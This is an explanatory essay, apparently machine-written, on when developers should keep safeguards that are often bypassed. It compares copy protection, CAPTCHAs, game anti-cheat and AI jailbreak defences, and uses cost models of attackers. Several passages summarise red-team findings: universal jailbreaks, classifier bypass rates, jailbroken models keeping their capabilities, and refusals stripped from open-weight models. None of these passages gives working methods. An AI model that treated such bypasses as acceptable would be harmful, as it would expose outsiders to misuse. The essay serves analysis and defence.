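# When developers should abandon safeguards that are routinely circumvented

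## What does it mean for a safeguard to be routinely circumvented?

A safeguard is a technical measure that a developer adds to a product to stop or limit its misuse. Examples include copy protection on a film, the puzzle on a sign-up page, the program that checks a gamer's computer for cheating tools, and the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a weapon. A bypass is any way of getting past a safeguard. "Circumvention", the word copyright law uses, means the same thing.

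People have found bypasses for all four, and many developers keep the safeguards anyway, sometimes for years. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on what "circumvented" means in each case, because a bypass demonstrated by one researcher is a very different problem from one that many teenagers have installed.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Digital rights management (DRM) is software that restricts the copying or use of content people have bought. The attacker is a customer, or someone who gets a copy from a customer, and the publisher stands to lose sales. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers, says such a system must ensure that customers cannot strip the encryption and pass the file on, cannot clone the licensed player onto another machine, and cannot break the licence's rules or detach them from the content.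 From outside, a bypass looks like an ordinary copy that works for anyone, which gamers call a crack. The best-known current target is Denuvo, a company that sells protection software to publishers of PC games. In September 2026 it sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games, including Resident Evil Requiem and Hogwarts Legacy, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

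A CAPTCHA is a test on a web page meant to let people through and keep automated programs out. Attackers usually run these programs to post spam, take over accounts or download files in bulk. The earliest tests, from the late 1990s, showed distorted text, and later ones showed grids of street photographs. Programs became able to solve both, according to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* A successful bypass is nearly invisible because the website records the program as a human visitor.

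Anti-cheat software detects or blocks cheating programs in online games. The attacker is a player, often a paying one, and the safeguard protects the game for the other players. Two kinds of cheat dominate in shooting games. One shows information that the game hides, such as opponents behind a wall, and the other aims the weapon automatically. Opponents see a player who is always ready for them or who never misses. However, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Anti-Cheat* that newer aiming cheats imitate a human hand to avoid notice.

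Jailbreak defences are meant to stop AI models from helping with harmful requests. Developers train a model to refuse such requests, and some add classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. The attacker is a user, but the people at risk are mostly outsiders who may never have touched the product, unlike in the other three fields. A bypass looks like a normal conversation that contains an answer the developer forbids. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Results have since been more mixed. In July 2026, the research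 organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each, while the other two withstood its attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

### From one expert's success to common practice

Bypasses usually spread gradually. An expert may demonstrate a bypass once in a laboratory and publish the result. Someone may then package it for others to buy or download. Eventually, most people who want to misuse the product may use the bypass, at which point the safeguard stops hardly anyone who tries.

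A safeguard is routinely circumvented when the people it targets get past it repeatedly and predictably. An expert's demonstration does not meet that test, because bypassing the safeguard still takes a lot of money, time, skill or risk for anyone who cannot repeat the expert's work. That changes once the bypass is sold or shared freely, since others can then buy it or download a copy they trust.

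The US cybersecurity agency CISA draws a similar line for software flaws. It keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that federal civilian agencies must fix by set dates, and adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of active exploitation. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines this as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Security research does not qualify, nor does a proof of concept, which is code showing that an attack would work. CISA accepts that publishing such code can make real attacks more likely, but does not treat publication as a sign that attacks have happened or will happen. The parallel with safeguards is imperfect because the catalogue also counts failed attempts, which would show that a safeguard is working.

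A Finnish court once had to decide when a circumvented safeguard stops being effective in law. European copyright rules protect only "effective" technical measures, those that achieve their protective purpose. In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court applied that test to the Content Scrambling System (CSS), the encryption on DVDs, which a Norwegian hacker had broken in 1999. *Keep on hacking* (Välimäki, 2007), written by the defence's own lawyer, reports that the court held CSS was no longer effective because ordinary users had for years been able to get dozens of easy-to-use programs that defeated it, many of them free. The court rejected the broader argument that a measure stops being effective as soon as security experts work out and publish a way to defeat it, and required that the method also be widely available and easy to use.

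The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the ruling a year later, as the digital rights group EDRi reported in *Finish CSS decision overturned* (2008), and an attempt to appeal further failed that December (Välimäki, 2009). The ruling is therefore no guide to the law, but it is still a sensible account of when a lock stops working against the general public.

Before that point, a safeguard that experts can beat may still stop nearly everyone else. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000) that "against the average user, anything works," while nothing works against the skilled attacker. AISI's tests give some idea of how wide the gap can be. Experts jailbroke two AI systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took more than seven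 hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A beginner with a search engine presumably had a fair chance against the earlier system and very little against the later one.

But Schneier also warns that if a single skilled person breaks the protection and writes a point-and-click tool, anyone can defeat a system that was secure against almost everyone. Biddle and colleagues call designs with this weakness "break-once, break everywhere", because whatever an attacker learns from breaking one copy also works on all the others. CSS was their model case. The code that defeated it spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although developing it was in principle a crime under US law.

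Denuvo's recent history shows the same slide at a slower pace. At the end of 2025, the piracy community produced a general bypass that anybody could obtain, but users had to turn off security features in Windows. McNally (2026) reports in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that some took the risk and some did not. Then voices38 began releasing conventional cracks without that drawback, one game after another. Denuvo sued over 26 alleged cracks, but more have appeared since it drew up that list, and voices38 responded to the lawsuit by announcing that everything would "continue as normal". By any reasonable standard, this is routine circumvention, although the number of cracked games doesn't show how many people play them without paying.

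The damage from one shared bypass also varies by field. A cracked game has had its protection removed, so nobody who downloads it has to get past that protection. A cheat has to run during every match, and anti-cheat software may detect it at any time, so sellers offer subscriptions, from one-day trials up to three months. Solving a CAPTCHA gets a program past a single check once. A jailbreak for a hosted AI model has to pass the developer's checks again each time someone uses it.

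In the definition, "the people it targets" means different people for different safeguards. A safeguard on a film or a game targets ordinary consumers, so an expert's success in a laboratory is weak evidence that they could do the same. If an AI safeguard is meant to stop a few capable and determined people from building a weapon, an expert tester resembles its targets much more closely. A demonstration by that tester is still not routine circumvention, but it gives the developer more reason to worry.

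### Who controls the machine

DRM and anti-cheat share a handicap. The protection runs on a computer that belongs to the attacker.

Security researchers call this the man-at-the-end attack, because the attacker is at the end of the line, with the product in hand. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, describe an attacker with full control of the device, who can watch the software run, take it apart and alter it, for example to skip a licence check or cheat in a game. The defender can rely only on protections inside the software itself and on any servers the developer runs elsewhere. Some cryptographic techniques offer strong guarantees, but they slow programs down by orders of magnitude, so few products can use them.

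Practical protections therefore aim only to delay an attack, raise its expected cost and lower the attacker's expected return. Judging them by whether somebody eventually broke them ignores that aim. It would be fairer to measure how much delay or cost they add, but this is hard to do. Basile and colleagues report that the field has no generally accepted method for evaluating protections, and that the commercial tools are expensive and opaque.

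Anti-cheat software is in a somewhat better position than copy protection. Collins and colleagues describe a weaker variant of the man-at-the-end attacker, a player on an unmodified copy of Windows who has downloaded a cheat. Most of the leading anti-cheat systems are signed by Microsoft and run in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, while the cheats lack that signature. Cheats were still on sale for every game the researchers studied, even though this advantage should in principle let the defender win. Because an online game needs a connection and an account, the developer can also ban a cheater's account.

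When a developer hosts an AI model in its own data centre, users only send and receive text, while the model, classifiers and records stay with the developer. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks and fix weaknesses for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists monitoring and blocking among the company's layers of defence, along with alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends) and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). By contrast, once copy protection is cracked, its vendor can strengthen the next release but cannot stop the cracked copies already on people's disks from working.

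CAPTCHAs are closer to the hosted case. The attacker controls the browser, but the website or its supplier decides who passes and can consider much more than the answer to the puzzle. Computer scientist Andreas Plesner's team at ETH Zurich built a model that solved one common CAPTCHA every time. Plesner told Live Science that once many puzzles had been solved from one internet address, that address started to get harder ones or was blocked.

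Some AI models fall outside the developer's side of this divide because companies publish their weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. The user of such an open-weight model is fully a man at the end. AISI found that people can cheaply remove the refusals a developer trained in and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts. A safeguard worth maintaining on a company's own servers may therefore be worth very little in the downloadable version.

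### What a developer can do about it

A developer whose safeguard attackers regularly beat has six options.

1. Keep it as it is. DVDs still carried CSS in 2007, eight years after the break.
2. Tighten it, so that a bypass costs more. Several AI companies have added training and real-time monitoring against biological misuse, and AISI credits these layers with much of the rise in the effort its experts needed.
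3. Loosen it, so that it blocks less. Schneier mentions game companies that allowed automated players into some of their tournaments and held the final rounds of others in person, on computers the company controlled.
4. Limit it in time. Denuvo charges publishers by subscription, and McNally describes games that launch with the protection and quietly lose it after a couple of months of sales.
5. Replace it with something else that does the same job. Newer services such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile show the visitor no puzzle and judge the device, the address and the browsing behaviour in the background.
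6. Drop it. The record company EMI took this route in 2007, when it began to offer music on Apple's iTunes Store without copy protection.

In nearly all of these cases the developer knew that attackers could beat the safeguard, but developers with that knowledge made six different decisions. Courts have also disagreed about whether such a safeguard is still effective. Three years before the Helsinki ruling, a federal court in California heard the same argument that CSS was ineffective because the means to defeat it were all over the internet. The court rejected this, comparing it to a claim that because skeleton keys are easy to find on the black market, "a deadbolt is not an effective lock to a door".

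The American court was applying a statute under which a measure only has to restrict access in the ordinary course of its operation, so its ruling doesn't settle whether a householder should pay for the deadbolt. That depends on how many burglars have the key, how much money or effort it took them to get it, whether the door has a second lock, and how often the residents get locked out.

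## How can a safeguard that keeps being beaten still prevent harm?

Online attackers who want money may be able to beat a safeguard, but they still have to decide whether the attack is worth it. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, calls cost the "principal brake on attacker effort" and argues that these attackers' average gain from an attack has to exceed its cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash.

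A safeguard can prevent harm even if everyone who tries to beat it succeeds, as long as the effort required deters some people from trying.

### Pricing attackers out

Suppose 100 people are thinking of attacking a product, and their possible gains range evenly from $0 to $100. If bypassing the safeguard costs $20, the 80 people who would gain more than that go ahead. If the developer raises the cost to $60, only 40 do. Every attack still succeeds, so the success rate stays at 100% even though the number of attacks has halved.

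The people with the least to gain drop out first. If each attack does as much harm as the attacker gains, total harm falls by a third, from $4,800 to $3,200, even though the number of attackers halves. Harm and gain can also differ widely. A vandal may destroy a lot and gain nothing, while a spammer can profit from a hijacked computer whose owner hardly notices.

A safeguard that can be beaten can still prevent harm if beating it takes longer than attackers are willing to persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could assess this for an AI model capable of helping a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered. It adds that time to the time the novice's project would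 have taken anyway, then compares the total with experts' estimates of how long such people persist.

For example, a novice whose project needs 60 answers, at three a day, takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting those answers past the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. Someone who gives up after a month never reaches it. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the chance of success averaged over how long people keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many from expert judgement.

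### Who pays for the bypass

The cost also depends on whether attackers can share the work. For someone who uses a bypass once, it is roughly

c = D/n + r

where D is the cost of finding the bypass, n is the number of people who share it, and r is the cost of each use. If a bypass takes $50,000 of expert work and 100,000 people share it, each person's share of D is 50 cents. A developer who makes the expert's job twice as hard adds only another 50 cents per person. A developer who adds a dollar to r adds the whole dollar for everyone.

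With copy protection, r is close to zero because a pirate only has to download the cracked game and risk malware. If the cracker shares the game for free, the pirate doesn't pay any of D either.

CAPTCHAs prevent harm almost entirely by making each repeated use take effort or money. A spammer who wants 10,000 accounts has to get past the test 10,000 times, each time using computing power or paying a solving service a small fee. Cheats and jailbreaks fall between this case and safeguards that only have to be beaten once, because many people can share the same method but each use carries some risk of detection.

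Before anyone shares a bypass, n is 1 and each attacker has to find all of D alone, which most can't do. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, a 2018 paper on how defenders picture their attackers, points out that most attackers could not exploit a new vulnerability until someone packaged it for them. A developer can therefore gain a lot by keeping n small, for instance by fixing weaknesses quickly or making copies of a product differ enough that a bypass for one fails on another.

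The same arithmetic determines how far a single attacker can expand. Making N attempts costs D + rN, so when r is tiny, doubling the number of victims adds almost nothing to the cost. Herley calls such attacks scalable and gives phishing emails and computer viruses as examples. He notes that most types of attack are not scalable, because they need human effort for each victim.

### Delay, poorer results, detection and intent

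A safeguard may be useful even if it only works for a while. Publishers who remove Denuvo a couple of months after a game's launch have paid to delay cracks, and one that appears after that costs them much less than one on launch day.

Delay can matter for AI misuse too, because a jailbreak doesn't cause a disaster the moment it appears. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when someone finds a universal jailbreak and a model's safeguards suddenly stop working. Novices trying to misuse the model were at various stages of their projects and still needed time to finish them. With the example settings, three months passed before the risk rose above the developer's limit. The simulated developer had promised to respond within one month, so it had time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The three-month figure depends on those settings, and the argument fails for any harm that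 takes only a few days or a handful of answers.

A bypass may also leave the attacker with a worse product, as the Denuvo bypass that weakened Windows security did. For AI models, researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology, so they could check the jailbroken models' accuracy. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

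That tax shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on a range of Anthropic's Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%. The strongest attack they tested got past the deployed classifiers 92–100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that needed reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. So an attacker who wants extended help may still get worse answers. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, nevertheless advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

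Detection raises r. If each use of a bypass carries a 5% chance of losing an account worth $60, the average use costs $3 more, even if the bypass itself is free. A ban is a greater loss when new accounts are hard to open, so the developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine also checks users' identities. It updates its models every 24 hours to resist jailbreaks it has learned about, and buys jailbreaks on the black market once they are cheap enough for a novice. Both measures make a bypass stop working sooner, so fewer people share D before someone has to find another.

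Banks can prevent much of the harm from a stolen password by detecting the fraud afterward, because they can reverse most transfers. The thief therefore also needs a money mule, someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Thieves can use each mule for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules limits this kind of theft far more than the difficulty of stealing passwords does.

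A deliberate bypass is also evidence of intent, even when the safeguard is weak, whereas a user who meets no safeguard may have misused the system by mistake. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, then bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after a person reviews the record.

Bypassing a safeguard is good evidence of bad intent only if honest people rarely have a reason to do it. If many DVD owners use a bypass program just to watch their own films on an unsupported computer, having that program is poor evidence of piracy. Similarly, some of the people who jailbreak AI models are safety researchers doing their jobs.

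### Why attackers leave many weak systems alone

Some safeguards survive because nobody finds them worth attacking at scale. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) note that most of the internet's users, then about two billion people, ignored most security advice. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts. Yet estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

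Security experts often say that a defender is only as safe as the weakest link. That makes sense if one attacker is studying one victim, but there aren't enough attackers to do this to two billion people. Florêncio and Herley instead imagine a crowd of attackers facing a crowd of users. Each attacker tries the same thing on a great many people without knowing who will fall for it. The expected profit is

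(1 − p) × S − C

where p is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, S is the sum over all the targets of the chance of success times the gain, and C is the cost of attacking them all. If the result is negative, a rational attacker doesn't bother, and even the people who would have fallen for the attack escape.

Their best-known example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million people targeted. The method is so simple that others will try it too, and if 100 attackers share the takings, the average return falls by a factor of 100. With $100 in each account, each attacker makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per target.

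This means that a safeguard with known holes can protect even users for whom it wouldn't block an attack, if it makes the attack as a whole unprofitable. But the 1% figures are invented, and the paper doesn't test its explanation for low rates of harm against other explanations. Its assumptions also fit some safeguards much better than others.

One assumption of Florêncio and Herley's model is that the attacker wants money and has no interest in any particular victim. They explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as well-resourced groups that pursue a chosen target. The model therefore fits a spammer facing a CAPTCHA quite well, a gamer who cheats to win less well, and someone who wants a weapon hardly at all. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* likewise warns that an attacker may care more about succeeding than about the size of the impact.

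In the model, attackers also compete for the same money, so each new thief reduces what the others can take. People who pirate games or get dangerous information from an AI model don't compete this way, because one person's copy takes nothing from another's.

The assumption that has become least reliable is that tailoring an attack to each victim isn't worth the effort. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that attackers who spend effort on each target have to concentrate on the few with visibly high value, which is why most people never experience most attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, remove much of that effort.

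Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from staff at the energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as conventional scanning software, and a much larger share of its results were real passwords. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the older tool. They thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely but expected prices to keep falling. The models they used date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far more capable.

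Small products may also become less safe. Developing an attack on an app with 10,000 users takes less work than developing one on an app with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly ignored small apps. If a model does the work, those apps may become worth attacking.

In the cost formula, automation pushes r towards zero, and a model that can find bypasses by itself also reduces D. In 2011, searching a million people's profiles for their dogs' names would have taken a criminal far too long to be worthwhile, but a program could plausibly do it now. Automation does less to reduce costs that don't come from labour, such as the loss of a paid account or a transfer that the bank reverses.

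### When attackers go elsewhere

The 2011 paper also discusses bank cards. Researchers had found a way to use a stolen European card without knowing its PIN, but Florêncio and Herley thought criminals didn't need this method, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked the protection altogether.

This was good for Europeans with chip cards, but it didn't necessarily reduce crime. Displacement means that attackers move to another product or method when a developer makes one harder to attack. To see how much displacement can matter, we can add a rival product that offers the same 100 attackers the same gains but costs $30 to bypass.

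| Situation | Attack this product | Attack the rival | Attack neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass costs $20 here, $30 at the rival | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Bypass costs $60 here, no rival exists | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Bypass costs $60 here, $30 at the rival | 0 | 70 | 30 |

When the rival is available, the developer sees attacks on its own product fall from 80 to zero, but total attacks fall only from 80 to 70.

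Real attackers don't always switch to another target or method when one is blocked. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement, in which offenders change where, when or how they offend, was the exception, and when it occurred it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

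CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review of studies published up to March 2021, found displacement more often, in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it. However, a study counted even if only a little crime had moved. The review also found the opposite effect, a fall in crime beyond the protected targets, in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for that.

These reviews are reassuring about burglary, but they are weaker evidence about software. Most of the displacement in the later review was from one place to another, and CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that much less is known about changes of target or tactic. Moving is also easier online. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, from 2019, describes it as effectively "free", because a spammer whose server is blacklisted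 can change its address.

Police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee fits this pattern. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that earlier takedowns and arrests considerably reduced activity, but often only briefly, and customers moved to other services. Adverts worked better in one case, where a few thousand pounds' worth kept demand for attacks on British targets flat for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise.

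Chips made payment cards harder to counterfeit, and in many countries fraudsters switched to purchases that don't require presenting a card, according to the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank. American card companies adopted chips in 2015. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that the fraud rate for these remote purchases with debit cards was still rising between 2021 and 2023, though so long after the change there may well be other causes. Judging whether chips were worth their cost would require looking at total fraud, not just counterfeit cards.

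How much displacement matters also depends on where people go. A would-be pirate who gives up and buys the game has done what the publisher wanted. Someone refused by a hosted AI model may download an open-weight model instead, and the safeguard then prevents only the extra harm that the better hosted model would have made possible.

### Attackers who will pay almost anything

The example with gains between $0 and $100 leaves out the attackers who worry some developers most. Suppose one more person joins the original 100, stands to gain $1 million and would do $1 million of harm. Raising the cost from $20 to $60 still removes 40 attackers, about half of those who would attack at $20. But the harm falls only from $1,004,800 to $1,003,200, less than 0.2%.

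*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that raising the cost of attacking systems shared by many financial AI agents discourages criminals who could make money more easily elsewhere, but barely deters a state preparing to cause disruption. It also argues that financial stability depends much more on that rare attacker than on the average one.

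Copy protection can reduce a publisher's losses even if the most determined pirates keep beating it, because those losses come from many people who each take a little, and deterring half of them helps. By contrast, a safeguard against biological weapons may prevent very little harm if it stops thousands of curious users but lets through the one person who could build a weapon.

A safeguard can still stop a determined person who lacks the money or skill to bypass it. The novices in the example by Clymer and colleagues have less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience, so a bypass that takes months of expert work may be beyond them, whereas a government can hire the experts.

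## Does stronger anti-cheat software reduce cheating in online games?

Sellers of game cheats advertise their prices and tell customers which products are currently working. Researchers can therefore check whether stronger anti-cheat software makes cheats more expensive. Collins and colleagues did this for 11 popular shooting games, mostly with data from late 2023. Cheats for the better-protected games cost more and failed more often. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people cheated as a result.

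### What cheats cost and how often they work

The researchers began with 80 websites, mostly in Europe and North America, that each drew more than 5,000 visits a month. A month's access to a cheat cost between $10 and $240. The researchers had no sales records, so they assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visitors bought something, a typical range for online shops. They estimated that the sites had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month in total and sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

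The true figures could be higher. When the game maker Bungie sued one seller, a payment company's records showed sales of 5,848 cheats for a single game over 19 months. The researchers' method would have predicted at most 3,699. Their estimate also leaves out Asian websites, sales through forums and free cheats. According to TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026), Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, cites an estimate of $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion a year from the threat intelligence firm Intorqa. The bottom of that range is about 70 times the top of the researchers' range. The two estimates may cover different things, but the gap is so wide that neither is a reliable guide to how many people cheat.

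Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests to measure how strong each game's protection was. The tests checked whether the anti-cheat software detected altered game files, harmless code inserted into the running game, or unapproved code in the kernel. The researchers then ranked the games by their test results and the severity of their penalties. Valorant came first and Fortnite second. Battlefield 1, which had almost no protection on the player's own computer, came last.

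The researchers compared their ranking of anti-cheat strength with the average price of each game's cheats on 21 websites. They also spent 37 days tracking nine websites that posted whether their cheats were working. The correlation between strength and price was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between strength and uptime, the share of time a cheat worked, was −0.765. Cheats for Valorant worked 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for Battlefield 1. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats.

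### How far the correlations can be trusted

Eleven games is a small sample, but the correlation with price is strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard calculation gives it a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.99. The interval for uptime is −0.94 to −0.3, so that correlation could be strong or fairly weak. The calculation treats the games as independent, which isn't quite right because several share an anti-cheat program. Some of the averages are also based on very few cheats, such as Battlefield 1's, which uses only three.

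The researchers devised the ranking themselves, and it covers only what happens on the player's computer. Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1 may have ranked low partly because the tests didn't trigger the checks for cheaters that they also run on the game's servers. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't buy cheats and run them in live matches, so the ranking gives little credit to software that is good at recognising known cheats. Still, the ranking would be unlikely to track prices this closely if it measured nothing important.

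Cheat prices could rise with the strength of anti-cheat software even if the software achieved nothing, because a publisher with a serious cheating problem may buy stronger protection and its players may also be willing to pay more for cheats. The downtime is harder to explain this way. In the shooter The Finals, half of the monitored cheats stopped working within a day of one update. A few days later, another update strengthened the anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline for two to seven days before coming back.

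Even if stronger software raises prices, prices don't measure how many players cheat. The nine websites offered 17 cheats for Valorant and 29 for Fortnite, so there was evidently still demand. In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked for the whole period. A Valorant player who picked the right cheat could have used it every day, although buyers couldn't know in advance which one would keep working.

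Some would-be cheaters may also switch to a game with weaker protection, which the study couldn't detect. Cheat sellers do adapt this way. After Bungie sued several cheat websites over its game Destiny 2, only one of them still sold a cheat for it, but all of them stayed in business.

### What publishers report

The most direct counts of cheating come from publishers, which have an interest in reporting low numbers. EA publishes a "match infection rate" for Battlefield 6, the percentage of matches it believes were affected by at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. EA claimed a rate of about 2% for the game's first week in October 2025, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Only 2% of Battlefield 6 matches during launch week were affected*. Its figures for four later months are below.

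| Month | Rate at start of month | Peak rate | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.53% | 3.09% | 580,389 |
| April 2026 | 2.39% | 4.95% | 168,568 |
| July 2026 (new definition) | 4.62% | 5.74% | 277,649 |
| September 2026 (new definition) | 3.51% | 3.64% | 439,945 |

The number of blocked attempts is a poor measure of how much cheating gets through. EA blocked more than three times as many attempts in December as in April, yet EA (2026) reported a much higher peak cheating rate for April. A low number can mean that few people tried to cheat or that the software failed to detect those who did.

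The infection rate depends on EA's judgement. In *Battlefield 6* (2026), an August update for players, EA explained that the rate had been rising without any matching change in known cheats or cheating groups. The rise came from players repeatedly reporting highly skilled opponents, especially those who spent most of their time in vehicles. EA now excludes people who attract reports over a long period but trigger no other warning and repeatedly pass a manual review. Kicevski (2026) notes in *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* that this change cut the figure for the end of June by almost a third, from 6.59% to 4.62%.

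By the end of September, cheaters affected 3.41% of matches, or about one in 29. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that EA was tracking 111 cheat programs, devices, sellers and communities, and counted 107 as disrupted. "Disrupted" can mean only that customers were warned the game might detect the cheat. If cheaters are spread evenly across 64-player matches, about one cheater per 1,800 players is enough to produce a rate of 3.41%.

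Some players have asked how EA can count the cheaters it doesn't catch, which PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* calls a valid question. EA estimates their number from weaker signals, such as reports from other players, and keeps the exact method secret to prevent abuse.

One policy change was close to an experiment. During the season that ended in July, EA exempted some players from a rule requiring a working security chip, and it says cheaters took advantage. It ended the exemption in the last days of August. At the start of September the cheating rate was well below its July level, but most of that fall must have come before the stricter rule could have had much effect. EA had also added new ways to detect cheats.

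Activision's claims are even harder to interpret. PCGamesN's *Less than 1% of Black Ops 7 beta cheaters got into a* match reports that, of the cheaters Activision detected in the October 2025 trial of Black Ops 7, the company said it spotted 97% within 30 minutes. That figure excludes cheaters it never detected. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* article reports that Activision had banned more than 263,000 cheaters in 2026 by July, but bans can rise because detection improves or because more people cheat.

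Overall, there is good evidence that strong anti-cheat software makes cheating more expensive and less reliable. Given the earlier reasoning about attackers' costs, it probably deters some casual cheaters, but nobody outside the companies has measured how many.

### Why anti-cheat software moved into the kernel

Windows prevents ordinary programs from freely reading or changing each other's memory, but code in the kernel has far fewer restrictions. A cheat that gets into the kernel can hide from an anti-cheat program with only ordinary privileges, so game companies began moving their anti-cheat software into the kernel in the mid-2000s.

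Some systems also start with the computer, because software that starts only when the game does may miss a cheat that someone loaded and hid earlier. Valorant's anti-cheat, Vanguard, was the only one in the study by Collins and colleagues that ran from startup, even when no one was playing.

Kernel access doesn't guarantee strong protection. Call of Duty: Warzone's anti-cheat had it and missed every kernel test. Overwatch 2's anti-cheat lacked kernel access but ranked higher, and cheats for the game were expensive. Overwatch 2's developer banned players for lighter offences than its competitors did and required a new phone number for each account, which made starting again after a ban more inconvenient.

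Cheats now run in the Windows kernel, as anti-cheat software already did. They commonly get in through flawed drivers, the small programs that let Windows control hardware, according to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*. These drivers are made by other companies and approved by Microsoft. Ransomware criminals have used the same weakness to switch off a victim's security software before the main attack.

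### What honest players put up with

A rootkit is malicious software that gives an attacker deep and hidden access to a computer. Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, compared four kernel-level anti-cheat systems with rootkits. They gave each system a point for each of seven traits:

- evading security tools or analysis
- disguising its own code
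- starting with the computer
- allowing remote control
- sending out data
- manipulating network traffic
- being hard to remove

A score of four or more counted as rootkit-like. FACEIT Anti-Cheat, which belongs to an independent platform for competitive matches, scored five and Vanguard scored four. BattlEye scored three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. For comparison, Flame, a real rootkit found in the Middle East in 2012, scored five.

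The score covers the software's methods and ignores its purpose, so it doesn't mean FACEIT is as dangerous as Flame. The score also gives equal weight to very different traits. FACEIT got its point for being hard to remove mainly because the company offered no clear removal instructions. Since anti-cheat companies reveal little, much of the evidence came from cheat developers and independent researchers.

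The privacy concern is still well founded. All four systems sent information about players' computers to the companies' servers, and Easy Anti-Cheat did so continuously, even for players it didn't suspect. In *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (2025), Alangari and Alharbi describe a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that EU law generally requires informed consent before anti-cheat software scans anything beyond the game itself. He found that most games' privacy policies and licence agreements mention such scanning only vaguely.

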